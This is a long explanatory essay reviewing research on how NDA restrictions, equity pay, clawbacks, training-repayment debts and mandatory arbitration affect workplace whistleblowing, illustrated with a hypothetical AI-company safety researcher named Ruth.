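Sojourner hadn't expected to see much difference right away because it seemed unlikely that many employees had heard of the new rules, the Minneapolis Star Tribune reported. People also often forget what they have signed. Sockin and colleagues mention Pariss Athena, who talked on a podcast about the racism she had experienced while working at a large technology company. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down because she had forgotten she was under an NDA.

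Workers may have learned about the laws from news coverage. The number of articles about NDAs in the three states peaked in the year before the laws took effect. Accounting for this coverage reduced the estimated effect on ratings by 20 percent and on concealment by 27 percent.

Publicity can increase external reports even when no contract changes. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied press releases about facilities that had broken safety rules, issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. After a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15 percent at nearby facilities in the same industry. The rise was larger when the press release highlighted OSHA's whistleblowing programme or when the news media picked it up. A company that removes a clause from its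 contracts may therefore get a smaller response than a state that passes a widely reported law, unless the company also tells its staff.

### Reports to federal agencies

Filing a complaint with a federal agency takes more effort than writing a Glassdoor review, and the employer is more likely to find out who made it. In their working paper, Sockin and colleagues found that sexual harassment charges filed with the EEOC rose by 26 percent overall after the reforms, by 33 percent among men and by 16 percent among women. The increase for women was not statistically distinguishable from zero, perhaps because their charges had already risen in the year before the laws.

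These numbers are less reliable than the Glassdoor results. The EEOC data don't identify industries, so the researchers could only compare states, and a state where #MeToo had a stronger influence might have seen more charges anyway. For OSHA inspections that followed a complaint, they could compare industries and estimated a 43 percent rise, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. The increase also came about a year after the laws, when workers had new reasons to complain about safety because of COVID-19.

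Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, compared these inspections at facilities in states that had restricted NDAs with those at facilities elsewhere. They found a significant increase in inspections that began with a whistleblower, and more reported violations, in the states with restrictions. The effect was stronger in firms where employees work longer hours and in industries that use NDAs heavily, the latter being what one would expect if the restrictions caused it. Injuries later fell at facilities that had such an inspection.

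In research on NDA laws, these complaints are the closest match to the kind of report Ruth might make, because the workers were warning an authority about physical danger. The rise in violations suggests that many of the complaints were justified, although inspectors who visit more workplaces will usually find more violations even if the complaints are no better than before. Workplace safety also has detailed rules, which help employees know that a hazard is unlawful, and an agency that can send an inspector, which gives them more reason to expect a response.

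Cheng and colleagues also found that after inspections in the states with new laws, injuries rose at the same companies' facilities in other states. Companies might have moved safety staff to the inspected sites, or hazardous work away from them. In either case, counting only the improvement at inspected sites would exaggerate the benefit of the laws.

### What reached the newspapers

Holstead and colleagues studied public disclosure through the press. They followed 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021 and compared those with headquarters in the three states with those based elsewhere. After the laws, the business press published 0.243 more articles per company per quarter, on an average of 3.9, or about one extra article a year.

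All of the increase was in non-financial news, mainly about legal issues, corporate social responsibility and crime. Financial news didn't change, which makes sense because the laws didn't affect ordinary business secrets. The share of negative articles rose by about one percentage point, and share prices reacted more strongly to negative articles than before, so the articles probably contained information that investors didn't already have.

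Holstead and colleagues also searched the articles for signs that journalists had spoken to employees or anonymous sources. Articles with such signs increased by 0.015 per company per quarter, a small fraction of the overall rise. Employees' true contribution to the rise could be larger, because reporters don't always reveal that an employee helped them, or smaller, because an anonymous source may be someone outside the company.

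The extra coverage came from companies that already received a lot of press attention, and mainly from those with many employees, perhaps because staff at a large company feel harder to identify. The increase could also reflect growing scrutiny of several of California's large technology companies in these years. The study partly controls for this by comparing companies within the same industry and quarter, and the increase appears in all three states. But assigning companies to states by headquarters is crude, because many of their employees worked elsewhere under different laws.

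### Did employers improve conditions?

If the possibility of exposure gives managers a reason to act, workplaces should improve once employees can talk. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, tested this using laws that 13 states passed between 2018 and 2020, most of them narrower than California's. They compared sites of the same company in states with and without a new law. In the states with new laws, injuries and violations fell, vacancies filled faster and fewer employees left.

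Their explanation is that when many employers use NDAs to hide bad conditions, job seekers can learn little from a lack of complaints, so even a good employer gains less in recruitment from making its workplace safer. If employees can speak, job seekers can see improvements, and companies have more reason to make them. This is a version of the leverage argument in which job applicants apply the pressure instead of a regulator. The effect may be weaker at AI developers, because applicants can learn from reviews that managers bully people, but probably not that the company skipped a test on an unreleased model.

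The findings come from an early draft, and they are hard to combine with those of Cheng and colleagues. If injuries rise at a company's sites in other states, comparing those sites with sites in the reforming states will overstate the improvement. deHaan and colleagues also found fewer violations, while Cheng and colleagues found more. Both results could be true if new complaints first exposed old problems and employers then fixed them, but the studies cover different sets of laws and don't establish that sequence.

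Some employers may have responded by avoiding people they expected to complain. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, which uses LinkedIn data on more than 50,000 startups, estimates that laws weakening NDAs in harassment cases reduced the hiring of women by about 8 percent. The drop was mainly among junior women and in small or male-dominated startups. More male managers also left. An AI developer could similarly become warier of hiring outspoken safety researchers if it could no longer restrict what they said, though the study didn't test this.

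### Whether managers heard more

The only item in the Glassdoor study that resembles internal reporting is the advice to management. This advice is public, although managers read these reviews and the Upjohn Institute calls it "a direct measure of worker voice". The writer may already have left the company, and managers may not know whom to ask for details. An employee might use the advice section to repeat something she has told her supervisor many times, or to say it for the first time because she was afraid to raise it at work. The estimated increase also rose from 3 percent in the working paper to 6 percent in the published article, so its size seems to depend on how the researchers did the analysis.

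Sockin and colleagues suggest in a footnote that NDAs may keep companies from learning what they need to change, because current employees hold back. Their estimates were somewhat larger for current than for former employees, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would only show that current employees had become more open on Glassdoor.

*Workplace Harassment Risk, Non-disclosure Agreements, and Information Flow* (Friebel, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses legal share trading by company insiders to infer how freely information moves within firms. If colleagues talk to each other more freely, insiders should know more about the business and make better trades. After states limited NDAs in harassment cases, this trading became more profitable and less frequent, which the researchers interpret as a sign that information was moving more easily. They think the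 laws reduced the risk of harassment and so made social contact between employees less fraught. That might help a junior employee approach a senior one with a safety concern, but trading profits are a very indirect measure of whether anyone did.

Hotline records would allow a much better test. Researchers could check whether internal reports rose after January 2019 in California's NDA-heavy industries, compared with its other industries and with the same industries in other states. A rise would support the leverage argument, while a fall would suggest that internal and external reporting are substitutes.

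## Evidence on stock options, clawbacks and repayment terms

The state laws on NDAs changed what employees could say. Pay can affect the decision to report even when an employee is free to speak, and much of the debate about AI developers has been about equity. People in that debate often confuse three arrangements that work differently.

Suppose Ruth warns that a new model is dangerous and the company delays the launch. If the share price then drops, her shares lose value along with everyone else's, although nobody has punished her. Under a clawback for speaking, the company takes her shares because of what she said, whether or not the warning changed anything. A misconduct clawback instead recovers pay from the people responsible for the problem, such as a manager who hid test results.

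| Arrangement | What triggers the loss | Who loses | Likely effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equity | The share price falls when a problem comes out | Everyone who holds shares | Discourages reports that would lower the price |
| Clawback for speaking | An employee criticises the company or breaks another promise | The person who spoke | Discourages the disclosures it covers |
| Misconduct clawback | The company finds misconduct or corrects its accounts | Those responsible, or senior executives in general | Unclear, because managers may prevent problems or hide them |

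Ordinary equity changes the earlier inequality in an odd way, since Ruth loses money only if her report works. Call that loss L. With no clawback in her contract, she reports if

p × (b − L) > c

In Ruth's earlier example, she holds $2 million in shares, p is 30 percent, b is $500,000 and c is $60,000. If a successful report would lower the share price by 10 percent, L is $200,000 and the left side is $90,000, which is more than c, so she reports. If it would lower the price by 20 percent, the left side is only $30,000 and she keeps quiet. If L is larger than b, a more responsive manager makes her less willing to report.

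L probably depends on whom she tells about the concern. Managers who hear about a fault early can fix it quietly, and the shares may then be worth more than if the model had caused an accident. Equity could therefore encourage her to report a fault internally and discourage her from disclosing it publicly.

### Companies that gave their staff more options

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, so it gains value as the share price rises. False accounts usually make a company look more profitable than it is, which pushes the share price up. An employee with options who exposes the accounts is likely to lose money.

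Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies take advantage of this. They identified 784 cases of alleged misreporting at 663 firms from shareholder class actions filed between 1996 and 2011. The cases covered 1,243 years of alleged violations. Their control group was every other firm in a standard database of executive pay.

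From the start of the misreporting until its discovery, the accused firms granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 percent of their shares, compared with 1.62 percent at control firms. The accused firms also granted more during this period than in years without violations, and their grants fell to 1.67 percent after discovery, according to Human Resources Online.

A second comparison covered only firms accused of misreporting. Firms with an employee whistleblower had granted options on 1.37 percent of their shares during the violation, compared with 2.44 percent at firms without one. Both figures are below 2.49 percent, probably because the periods differ slightly. Rajgopal summed up the finding for the Wall Street Journal by saying that companies compensate employees for not speaking up.

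He went further in AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), where he said even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing she has seen. The study can't establish that, because it measures the total options a company granted, and nobody knows which employees had seen the false accounts or how many options they held. It also covers only whistleblowing that became known outside the company. If an accountant told her manager about a false entry and the manager corrected it, no lawsuit followed and the firm may have ended up in the control group.

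### Sloan's criticism and a later test

In a published discussion of the study, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for research that could rule out other explanations. He suggested that a company short of cash may be tempted to make its accounts look better and may also pay its staff in options because it can't afford salaries. Alternatively, a company may first inflate its share price and then use options because its overvalued shares are a cheap way to pay people. In both cases, options and misreporting would occur together even if no executive had thought about whistleblowers.

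These explanations account less easily for the gap between firms with and without a whistleblower. But the difference in averages could partly reflect the types of company being compared, because a large, established company usually grants a smaller percentage of its shares than a young technology firm and has more employees who might speak up.

Three years later, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested both of Sloan's explanations on a wider set of companies, most of which nobody had accused of fraud, using 9,508 firm-years of data from 2004 to 2016. When ordinary employees' options increased, so did earnings management, which means making choices to improve reported profit. Some firms offered customers unusually generous credit. Others made more goods than they needed, which spreads the factory's fixed costs over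 more units and makes each one look cheaper to produce.

Neither a shortage of cash nor overvalued shares explained this pattern, though firms short of cash seemed to grant more options. The pattern was stronger at firms with fewer employees, where one person's work has more effect on the share price, and weaker at firms with more independent boards. These differences make the link between options and doctored results harder to dismiss as a coincidence. The findings don't settle the argument about silence, because Holderness and colleagues measured what firms did with their earnings and couldn't tell whether executives or ordinary staff were responsible.

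The form of pay may matter more than the amount. *Why Do Companies Cook the Books?* (Murray, 2023) describes a study by Christopher Armstrong and colleagues of accountants' pay at 384 listed US firms between 2000 and 2004. Firms that paid their accountants more in total had better financial reports, while those that relied more on bonuses and equity had worse ones. Both relationships were stronger where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. Armstrong doubts that junior accountants would start the misreporting, but finds it more plausible that they would ignore it. If safety testers behave the same way, a developer could reduce L without making them poorer by paying them more in salary and less in equity. However, this study also shows only a correlation, and well-run firms might both pay their accountants properly and report honestly.

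### What people say they would do

In an experiment, researchers can assign the pay arrangement themselves, so the results don't depend on which companies choose to grant options. But participants usually only say what they would do.

*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a 2020 conference paper by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, describes the experiment closest to Ruth's situation, since it involved an internal report. The 211 participants had all received stock options from an employer, and most were managers, controllers or executives. They read about a department manager who discovers that her division's head keeps recording expenses as assets, which inflates profits. Options make up about 80 percent of the department manager's yearly pay. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report the division head through an anonymous hotline website.

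The researchers varied whether a quarter of the options vested the next day or in four years, and whether the strike price was $20 or $40 when the shares were trading at $30. If the holder could exercise an option immediately, it would bring in $10 a share at the $20 strike price and nothing at $40.

Employees with valuable options about to vest were the most willing to report, with an average of 6.04. They should have been the most reluctant if employees simply protected their money. The next highest group, at 5.80, had options that were worth nothing yet and would not vest for years. The other two groups averaged roughly 5.5. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something to lose want to stop the damage to the company quickly.

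They also found a less flattering explanation, which is that someone who can sell their stock first has little to lose from reporting fraud afterwards. Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65 percent said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud, and most of those asked knew that this was insider trading. However, participants who planned to sell were no more likely to say they would report the fraud.

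The paper's conclusion on whether options silence people in general matches Sloan's. Participants with options averaged 5.69 and a separate control group of 216 salaried workers averaged 5.85, a difference that was not statistically significant. But this is a poor test, since 57 percent of the control group had held stock options at some point. The groups also differed in other ways, including experience and the share of women. The result for vesting and strike price is more useful because the researchers assigned those conditions. However, the differences are about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the significance tests were one-tailed, which is a more lenient standard. The manuscript was also still under revision.

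Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared restricted stock, which the holder can't sell until a set date, with unrestricted stock, and varied the reward for reporting. When the reward was large, managers with restricted stock were more likely to report than those with unrestricted stock. Without a large reward, restricted stock could undermine reporting. The large rewards represented those the Dodd-Frank Act offers to people who report to the SEC, so the result applies mainly to external reports.

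Ruth's position is closer to the second case because she can't sell her shares until the company arranges a sale, and no agency pays a reward for a warning about a dangerous model if no law has been broken. A follow-up study is consistent with this. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (Scheetz, 2021) found that people in listed companies tended to be more willing to report when their restricted stock vested further in the future, while people in private companies were less willing. The reason for the difference isn't obvious, but it may be that staff in private companies have no market to sell in and depend more on their managers' goodwill.

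Participants risked nothing by giving any of these answers. An average of 5.7 out of 7 would mean that most people report fraud, which is not the case in real workplaces. *Business Ethics in Organizations*, a laboratory experiment with students, paired 111 "employees" with "managers" who could keep money intended for charity. Reporting a manager cost both of them money. Eighty-eight managers took the money, and only 33 of their employees (38 percent) reported it. Students playing for small sums are in a very different position from an engineer with $2 million in shares, but the experiment at least measured what people did.

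### Taking pay back from executives

Misconduct clawbacks are meant to influence the people who cause or conceal a problem. They could also affect reporting, because a manager who may lose her bonus over a hidden fault has a reason to want to hear about it early, but also a reason to deny that it is a fault.

Since 2023, US stock exchanges have had to require such a policy from every company they list. The SEC's rules (2022) require a company that has to correct its accounts because of a serious reporting failure to recover the excess incentive pay its executives received over the previous three financial years. If an executive received a $1 million bonus but would have received $600,000 based on the corrected profit, she owes $400,000. She owes it even if the error was honest and someone else made it, so the rule is broader than a clawback for misconduct. It covers only executive officers,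 so it would not apply to someone in Ruth's job.

The early signs from the SEC's clawback rule are fairly good. University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) describes a working paper that compared companies new to clawbacks with companies that had already adopted them voluntarily. Those new to clawbacks hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees. They didn't raise their chief executives' pay to make up for the risk, which surprised one of the researchers, Bryce Schonberger. Better accounting might catch mistakes before anyone needs to report them. But Schonberger says it will take years to learn whether the rule reduces misreporting, because errors are slow to surface.

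Few executives have lost money to clawbacks so far. Macy's, the department store chain, recovered $600,000 in bonuses in 2025 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses. Companies that correct their accounts are supposed to indicate on their annual reports whether they had to analyse what executives owed. About 72 percent of companies that made corrections in 2025 did not flag an analysis, according to National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule Restatements and Related Clawbacks Quarterly*, though the share fell to 28 percent in the last quarter.

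The main evidence that clawbacks make managers hide errors comes from the experiment in *Why Do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, which the lawyer Cydney Posner summarises. Earlier studies had found that companies with voluntary clawbacks corrected their accounts less often, and many people took this to mean fewer errors. The experiment tested whether executives were resisting the corrections instead.

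The study involved 112 senior finance officers with an average of 20 years' experience. Each imagined being the chief financial officer of a company whose auditor wanted to correct last year's accounts, which would trigger a clawback. Half had $1 million of incentive pay, out of a total of $2.5 million, and the other half had $2 million. The auditor either knew the industry well or did not.

When the auditor knew the industry, the amount of incentive pay made little difference to whether executives agreed to the correction. When the auditor did not, executives with more incentive pay were about 40 percent less likely to agree. Their most common objection was that the auditor's method was subjective. Everyone in the experiment faced a possible clawback, so the results show the effect of putting more money at risk but not how the same people would have behaved without a clawback.

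These executives heard bad news from an auditor, not an employee, but they were in a similar position to a manager who hears an internal report. Money influenced their answer when the evidence was open to argument, as evidence about dangerous abilities in an AI model often is. A clawback on executives' pay might therefore lower Ruth's p if her results are ambiguous. The clawback would probably do less harm if the company had to send disputed results to a recognised expert with no bonus at stake.

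Jennifer Nichol found in an experiment that contracts with financial penalties can motivate people but also tend to make them misreport their results, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2019). The University of Melbourne's *Incentives and Corporate Decisions* describes how managers under clawbacks protect their reported performance by legal means, such as cutting research spending. A manager at an AI company might similarly run fewer tests so that there is less to report.

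A company could instead penalize employees for staying silent. Boo, Ng and Shankar (2016) found that participants who were close to the wrongdoer were more willing to report when keeping quiet would cost them money, and Chen, Nichol and Zhou (2017) found that such penalties worked better where people believed that others would report too. Like most of this research, both experiments measured intentions. Under such a penalty at an AI developer, a manager would lose her bonus if she received a safety warning and failed to pass it on, but would keep it if she escalated a problem that later turned out badly.

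Since 2015, British rules have required large banks to be able to recover bonuses from senior staff for at least seven years. The grounds include serious failures of risk management as well as personal misconduct, so a manager who ignored a warning could in principle lose several years of bonuses. There seems to be no study of whether British bankers reported more problems internally after the rules took effect, or whether their managers became more reluctant to hear about them.

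### Clawbacks for speaking

No study seems to have measured how reporting, inside or outside a company, changes when the employer can take back equity because an employee spoke up. OpenAI threatened departing employees' vested equity in this way, and the finance firms made deferred pay depend on a statement that the employee had filed no complaint. We know the terms in both cases, but nobody counted the people who kept quiet because of them.

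The findings on stock options should not be used to fill this gap. Without a clawback, Ruth would lose money only if her report succeeded, and a 10 percent fall in the share price would reduce her $2 million by $200,000. With a clawback, she could lose all of it even if her disclosure changed nothing. The company would also decide whether to use the clause, but it can't decide how the market reacts. These differences suggest that a clawback would deter more people from public criticism than ordinary equity does, provided they thought the company might use it.

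In one respect, ordinary equity could be worse than a clawback for speaking. If the share price falls, Ruth's colleagues lose money too, so they have a reason to discourage her or refuse to back her up. A clawback for speaking doesn't affect their shares, and it might even turn them against the company.

A contract term can create this kind of risk without mentioning speech. According to Mondaq's *Clawback Enforcement Under SEC Rule 10D-1*, many companies have clawbacks that go well beyond the SEC's rule and cover reputational harm or a breach of restrictive covenants. A board might have adopted a reputational harm clause with a disgraced chief executive in mind, but the wording may also cover an employee who harms the company's reputation by telling a newspaper about a dangerous product. If the clause applies to ordinary staff, an exception for reports of misconduct and danger would remove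 most of the problem.

### Owing money for leaving early

Nurses and pilots rarely have much equity to lose, but some owe their employer money if they leave before a set date. The employer usually describes the debt as the cost of training. A hospital may charge a new nurse for her induction programme, and a small airline may charge a pilot for qualifying on its aircraft. Employers who pay for useful training can reasonably worry that people will leave once they have it. The objection is that the employer may charge far more than the training cost, or charge for training it had to provide anyway.

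Good figures on how common these terms are seem scarce. A 2020 poll by Cornell University's Survey Research Institute found that nearly 10 percent of American workers surveyed had a training repayment agreement. The Department of Labor's *Solicitor of Labor Enforcement Report* for fiscal year 2024 lists such "stay or pay" terms among seven coercive contract provisions that the department's lawyers oppose, and says that the department has found many contracts with such provisions.

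The department argues that workers who fear the cost of leaving may stay in unsafe jobs, and that coercive terms may make them less willing to report externally by filing a complaint or helping an investigator. Its evidence comes from cases, not surveys, so it shows how employers use these terms but not how many workers the terms deter from reporting.

Advanced Care Staffing recruited nurses from the Philippines to work in the United States under a contract that required them to stay for three years. Disputes had to go to arbitration, where the loser would pay the winner's legal fees, and the company could also seek its lost profits. The US Department of Labor sued in 2023 to stop the company from pursuing nurses in this way. In May 2024 a federal court refused to dismiss the case, holding that the company's demands might amount to an unlawful kickback of the nurses' wages.

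A nurse who would owe her employer money if she left can't easily resign in protest when her ward has too few staff. It is hard to predict whether this makes her more or less likely to tell her manager. In Hirschman's terms, making exit harder could increase voice, because she has to live with the problem unless someone fixes it. But if dismissal also triggers the debt, complaining becomes riskier, and a manager who knows she can't easily leave may feel less pressure to respond. Comparing incident reports from nurses with and without these debts would help settle this, but no one appears to have made such a comparison for nurses or pilots.

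California has since banned most of these terms. Its law, AB 692, applies to contracts signed from January 2026 and stops employers from making workers repay a debt because the job has ended. Exceptions include tuition that leads to a qualification the worker can use elsewhere.

Another exception covers signing bonuses, so it matters more to someone like Ruth. A company may ask for part of the bonus back if the employee leaves within two years, as long as it sets this out in a separate agreement, gives her time to consult a lawyer and reduces the debt in proportion to the time she has worked. If Ruth received $100,000 and resigned after six months, she could owe $75,000. She would owe nothing if the company laid her off, but it could demand repayment if it dismissed her for misconduct. An employer that treated an unwelcome safety report as misconduct would therefore have a claim on her bonus,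 and Ruth would have to show that the report was the real reason for her dismissal.

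## What is known about mandatory arbitration and reporting

If Ruth had to prove that an AI developer dismissed her over a safety report, a mandatory arbitration clause would send her claim to an arbitrator instead of a court. Nearly all the research on these clauses counts legal claims, which employees bring after an employer has harmed them. It rarely counts internal reports, external reports or public disclosures, so any effect on reporting has to be inferred.

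### Why a private hearing might keep people quiet

Arbitration could discourage reporting by weakening the remedy for retaliation. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an internal report will get her fired, which would cost her $1 million in salary and unvested shares. If she expects to recover $400,000 in court, the expected cost of retaliation is 10 percent of $600,000, or $60,000, as in the earlier example. If she expects only $100,000 from an arbitrator, the expected cost rises to $90,000. Ruth valued her report at $150,000, so she would still speak up. But a colleague with a vaguer worry, who valued his report at $75,000, would speak up only if he could go to court.

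The secrecy of arbitration could also affect reporting. Horton (2026), in *The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act*, quotes the rules of two arbitration providers, which require the provider and the arbitrator to keep hearings private or confidential. If three employees had already brought arbitration claims against a manager who hid test results, a fourth might think she was alone and expect nobody to believe her, and a regulator could miss the pattern. Packin and Edwards (2016), in *Regulating Culture*, argue that public lawsuits make enforcement more likely and that companies respond faster when their reputation is at risk.

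But secrecy also protects the person who complains. Linda Friedman, a lawyer who has sued large financial firms, says in Bloomberg Government's *Sexual Misconduct Plaintiffs Seek Arbitration Despite #MeToo Law* (2025) that a public harassment claim will follow an employee "like a scarlet letter". Some people who could now go to court choose arbitration or a settlement for this reason. A private hearing may make reporting less frightening for an employee who worries more about her next employer than her current one.

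Arbitration may also make it harder to find a lawyer. Lawyers who represent employees often work for a share of the winnings, so they have little reason to take a case they expect to lose or one that will bring a small award. Without a lawyer, few employees can bring a claim. Companies can also take employees to arbitration, as Meta did with its former employee Sarah Wynn-Williams over her book.

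Defenders of arbitration reply that court is a poor option for most employees. *Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500* (Horton, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Samuel Estreicher, who wrote that without arbitration there would be a "cadillac" system for a few employees and a "rickshaw" system for the many. Lawsuits can take years, and federal judges dismiss many discrimination cases before trial. A quick, cheap hearing might therefore be worth more to a cashier with a $10,000 claim than a right to sue that she can't afford to use. If so, arbitration would reduce what she stands to lose by reporting. The argument is weaker for Ruth, whose lost pay would be large enough to interest a lawyer.

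### Claims that nobody files

Alexander Colvin, who studies workplace disputes at Cornell University, surveyed 627 private employers in 2017 for the Economic Policy Institute's *The growing use of mandatory arbitration*. He found that 54 percent required nonunion employees to arbitrate, up from about 2 percent of companies in a 1992 study. In California the share was 67 percent. The employers with this requirement employed 56 percent of the workers, and Colvin used that share to estimate that arbitration clauses bound 60 million Americans.

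That number is probably somewhat high. The survey covered only workplaces with at least 50 employees, but Colvin applied the percentage to all nonunion workers in the private sector, and large employers use the clauses more than small ones. The estimate leaves out union members, such as pilots at many airlines, whose grievances go through a separate arbitration system that unions and employers run together.

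In a partial update, Horton found that 53 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, made at least some nonunion workers arbitrate. However, only 23 of the 260 employment clauses he could date came from 2021 or later, and about a tenth covered a narrow group of workers, so the study provides little evidence about recent changes.

Very few workers under mandatory arbitration clauses file a claim. The American Arbitration Association, the largest provider, received 2,879 employment cases in 2016 and handles about half of the national total. That implies roughly 5,760 cases a year nationwide, or one for every 10,400 workers under a clause. In *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration*, Estlund (2018) estimated how many claims these workers would file if they filed as often as employees go to court. According to Colvin's report, her estimate was between 206,000 and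 468,000 a year. The Regulatory Review cites a higher figure from her, of up to 722,000 missing claims. Even on the lowest estimate, about 97 percent of the expected claims are never filed.

A gap this large is hard to explain away, but people who gave up may not account for all of it. The estimate assumes that workers under an arbitration clause have disputes as often as other workers. Some may settle before filing, and others may sue in court without the employer objecting. Companies that use arbitration may also be better at resolving complaints early.

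Maffie (2019), in *Labor Standards Violations and Employment Arbitration*, found some support for this last explanation. He compared the arbitration policies of 368 large companies with the wage violations that the Department of Labor found in inspections. Companies with arbitration had fewer violations and owed less in back pay. Maffie suggests that arbitration may be part of a wider system for dealing with conflict as early as possible, which could include listening to internal reports. But the department begins many inspections because a worker has complained, so companies whose workers keep quiet might also have fewer recorded violations.

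### Win rates and awards

Colvin reports that employees win less often in arbitration than in court and receive less money when they win. The figures people quote for these differences can be very misleading. Working Now and Then, a law firm's blog, contrasts a win rate of under 2 percent at the two largest arbitration providers between 2016 and 2020 with 36.4 percent in federal court. Such a large gap may come mostly from counting different things.

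The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and runs the industry's arbitration forum, publishes statistics that show how easily this can happen. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-06* (2026) reports that 10,393 disputes between investors and brokers closed from 2021 to 2025, and that arbitrators awarded damages to the investor in 409 of them. Investors won 4 percent of all closed cases, 29 percent of the cases that ended in an award, and 43 percent of the cases that arbitrators decided after a full hearing. Most of the cases that ended without an award were settled, and many of those investors presumably received something.

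Even with a consistent count, comparing arbitration with court would involve a selection problem, because different cases go to each. Judges remove many weak cases before trial, so the ones that reach a jury are stronger than average. If arbitration is cheaper, it may attract small or doubtful claims that nobody would have taken to court, which would lower the win rate and the average award even if every arbitrator were fair. But lawyers who distrust arbitration may accept only their best cases there, and the figures would then understate the disadvantage to employees.

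Colvin still thinks employers do better in arbitration. He told Bloomberg Government that workers lose the pressure of publicity and that arbitration settlements are much smaller than jury verdicts. The first point is persuasive, but the second compares settlements with verdicts when most court cases also settle. Arbitration probably weakens workers' remedies on average, but these comparisons can't show by how much.

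### Which claims can still go to arbitration

Courts enforce arbitration clauses under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. Congress has exempted some employee claims, including two types relevant to reporting.

| Claim | Can the employer insist on arbitration if the employee signed a clause before the dispute? |
|---|---|
| Retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No, since 2010 |
| Retaliation under the Commodity Exchange Act | No, since 2010 |
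| Retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act's own provision | Usually, though courts have disagreed |
| Sexual harassment or assault | Not if the employee prefers court, since March 2022 |
| Most other claims, including retaliation under California law | Usually |

The third row results from odd drafting. Dodd-Frank barred forced arbitration of whistleblower claims under older statutes, but Congress didn't include the same ban for the new claim the act created. In *Khazin* (2014), a federal appeals court took the omission to mean that employers could send those claims to arbitration. A Connecticut court decided the opposite in *Wiggins* (2015). When Packin and Edwards reviewed the decisions in 2016, most courts favoured arbitration. A bank employee dismissed after reporting fraud to both her manager and the SEC might therefore have to pursue her Sarbanes-Oxley claim in court and her Dodd-Frank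 claim before an arbitrator.

Ruth's claim under California's section 1102.5 falls in the last row. California lawmakers tried to help employees like her in 2020 by making it a crime for employers to force arbitration on workers. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides such laws. A state law meant to let AI safety staff take retaliation claims to court would probably face the same obstacle, but Congress could write an exception, as it did for Sarbanes-Oxley claims.

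### Reporting in finance after 2010

Finance should be a good place to look for an effect on reporting, because arbitration is well established there. The New York Stock Exchange wrote it into its constitution about two centuries ago, and FINRA's rules now require brokers and their firms to arbitrate certain disputes with each other. *Gilmer*, the 1991 Supreme Court decision that encouraged other employers to adopt arbitration clauses, also arose in the securities industry.

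The Dodd-Frank Act's 2010 ban on arbitrating Sarbanes-Oxley claims comes close to a natural experiment. The National Law Review quotes a court that said the ban "takes away no substantive right but simply changes the tribunal". If private hearings had kept people quiet, employees who had signed an arbitration clause should have reported more fraud once they could go to court. But the Act also created the SEC's award programme and a separate retaliation claim, so comparing reporting before and after 2010 would not isolate the ban's effect. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by comparing companies that had used arbitration clauses with companies that had not. There seems to be no such study of either internal reports or tips to the SEC.

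One case shows why people worry about mandatory arbitration, though individual cases can't make up for the missing evidence. Johnny Burris, a JPMorgan broker in Arizona, told his supervisors several times that he objected to pressure to sell the bank's own expensive investment products to his mostly retired clients. The bank fired him in late 2012, and he then went to the SEC and the New York Times. He claimed retaliation in arbitration, and the panel ruled for the bank in 2014. The following year, JPMorgan agreed to pay $307 million to settle allegations about its business practices.

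Packin and Edwards take the settlement as a sign that Burris's concerns had merit, although it doesn't prove that the panel was wrong about why the bank fired him. His case also shows that the prospect of arbitration doesn't stop everyone from speaking up, since he reported internally more than once, reported externally and went public. Whether his defeat discouraged his colleagues is unknown.

FINRA's forum is also less secret than most. FINRA publishes every award, so a broker can look up how those cases ended. But of the 5,950 disputes within the industry that closed from 2021 to 2025, only 24 percent ended in an award, while 59 percent settled. John Garner, a lawyer who lost an employment case in the forum, told Type Investigations (2018) that many employment lawyers don't know its procedures, which could make it harder for a broker to find help.

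### Harassment complaints after 2022

The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act took effect in March 2022. It lets an employee who alleges sexual harassment or assault go to court even if she has signed an arbitration clause. Supporters had argued that arbitration helped abusers by keeping earlier complaints secret, so an increase in reporting would have been an obvious sign that the law was working.

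Horton collected the 230 available court decisions that applied the law up to August 2025. Judges blocked arbitration at least partly in 123 of them and found that the law did not apply in 105. In 68 of those 105, it did not apply because the dispute or claim was too old, a problem that will disappear with time. Nearly half of the decisions came from California trial courts, mainly because one legal database includes so many of them. The count also misses disputes that settled early and those in which the employer didn't try to enforce its clause, so it shows how judges read the law but not whether more people complained.

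Some courts have read the act very broadly. Because it refers to the whole "case", they let an employee with a harassment claim bring all her other claims to court too. Kirsten Tiger, a bartender at a California country club, was able to sue over missed meal breaks and an unpaid bonus as well as harassment. If Ruth's manager had harassed her and also punished her for a safety report, she might keep both claims in court. The act wouldn't help her if he had only punished her for the report.

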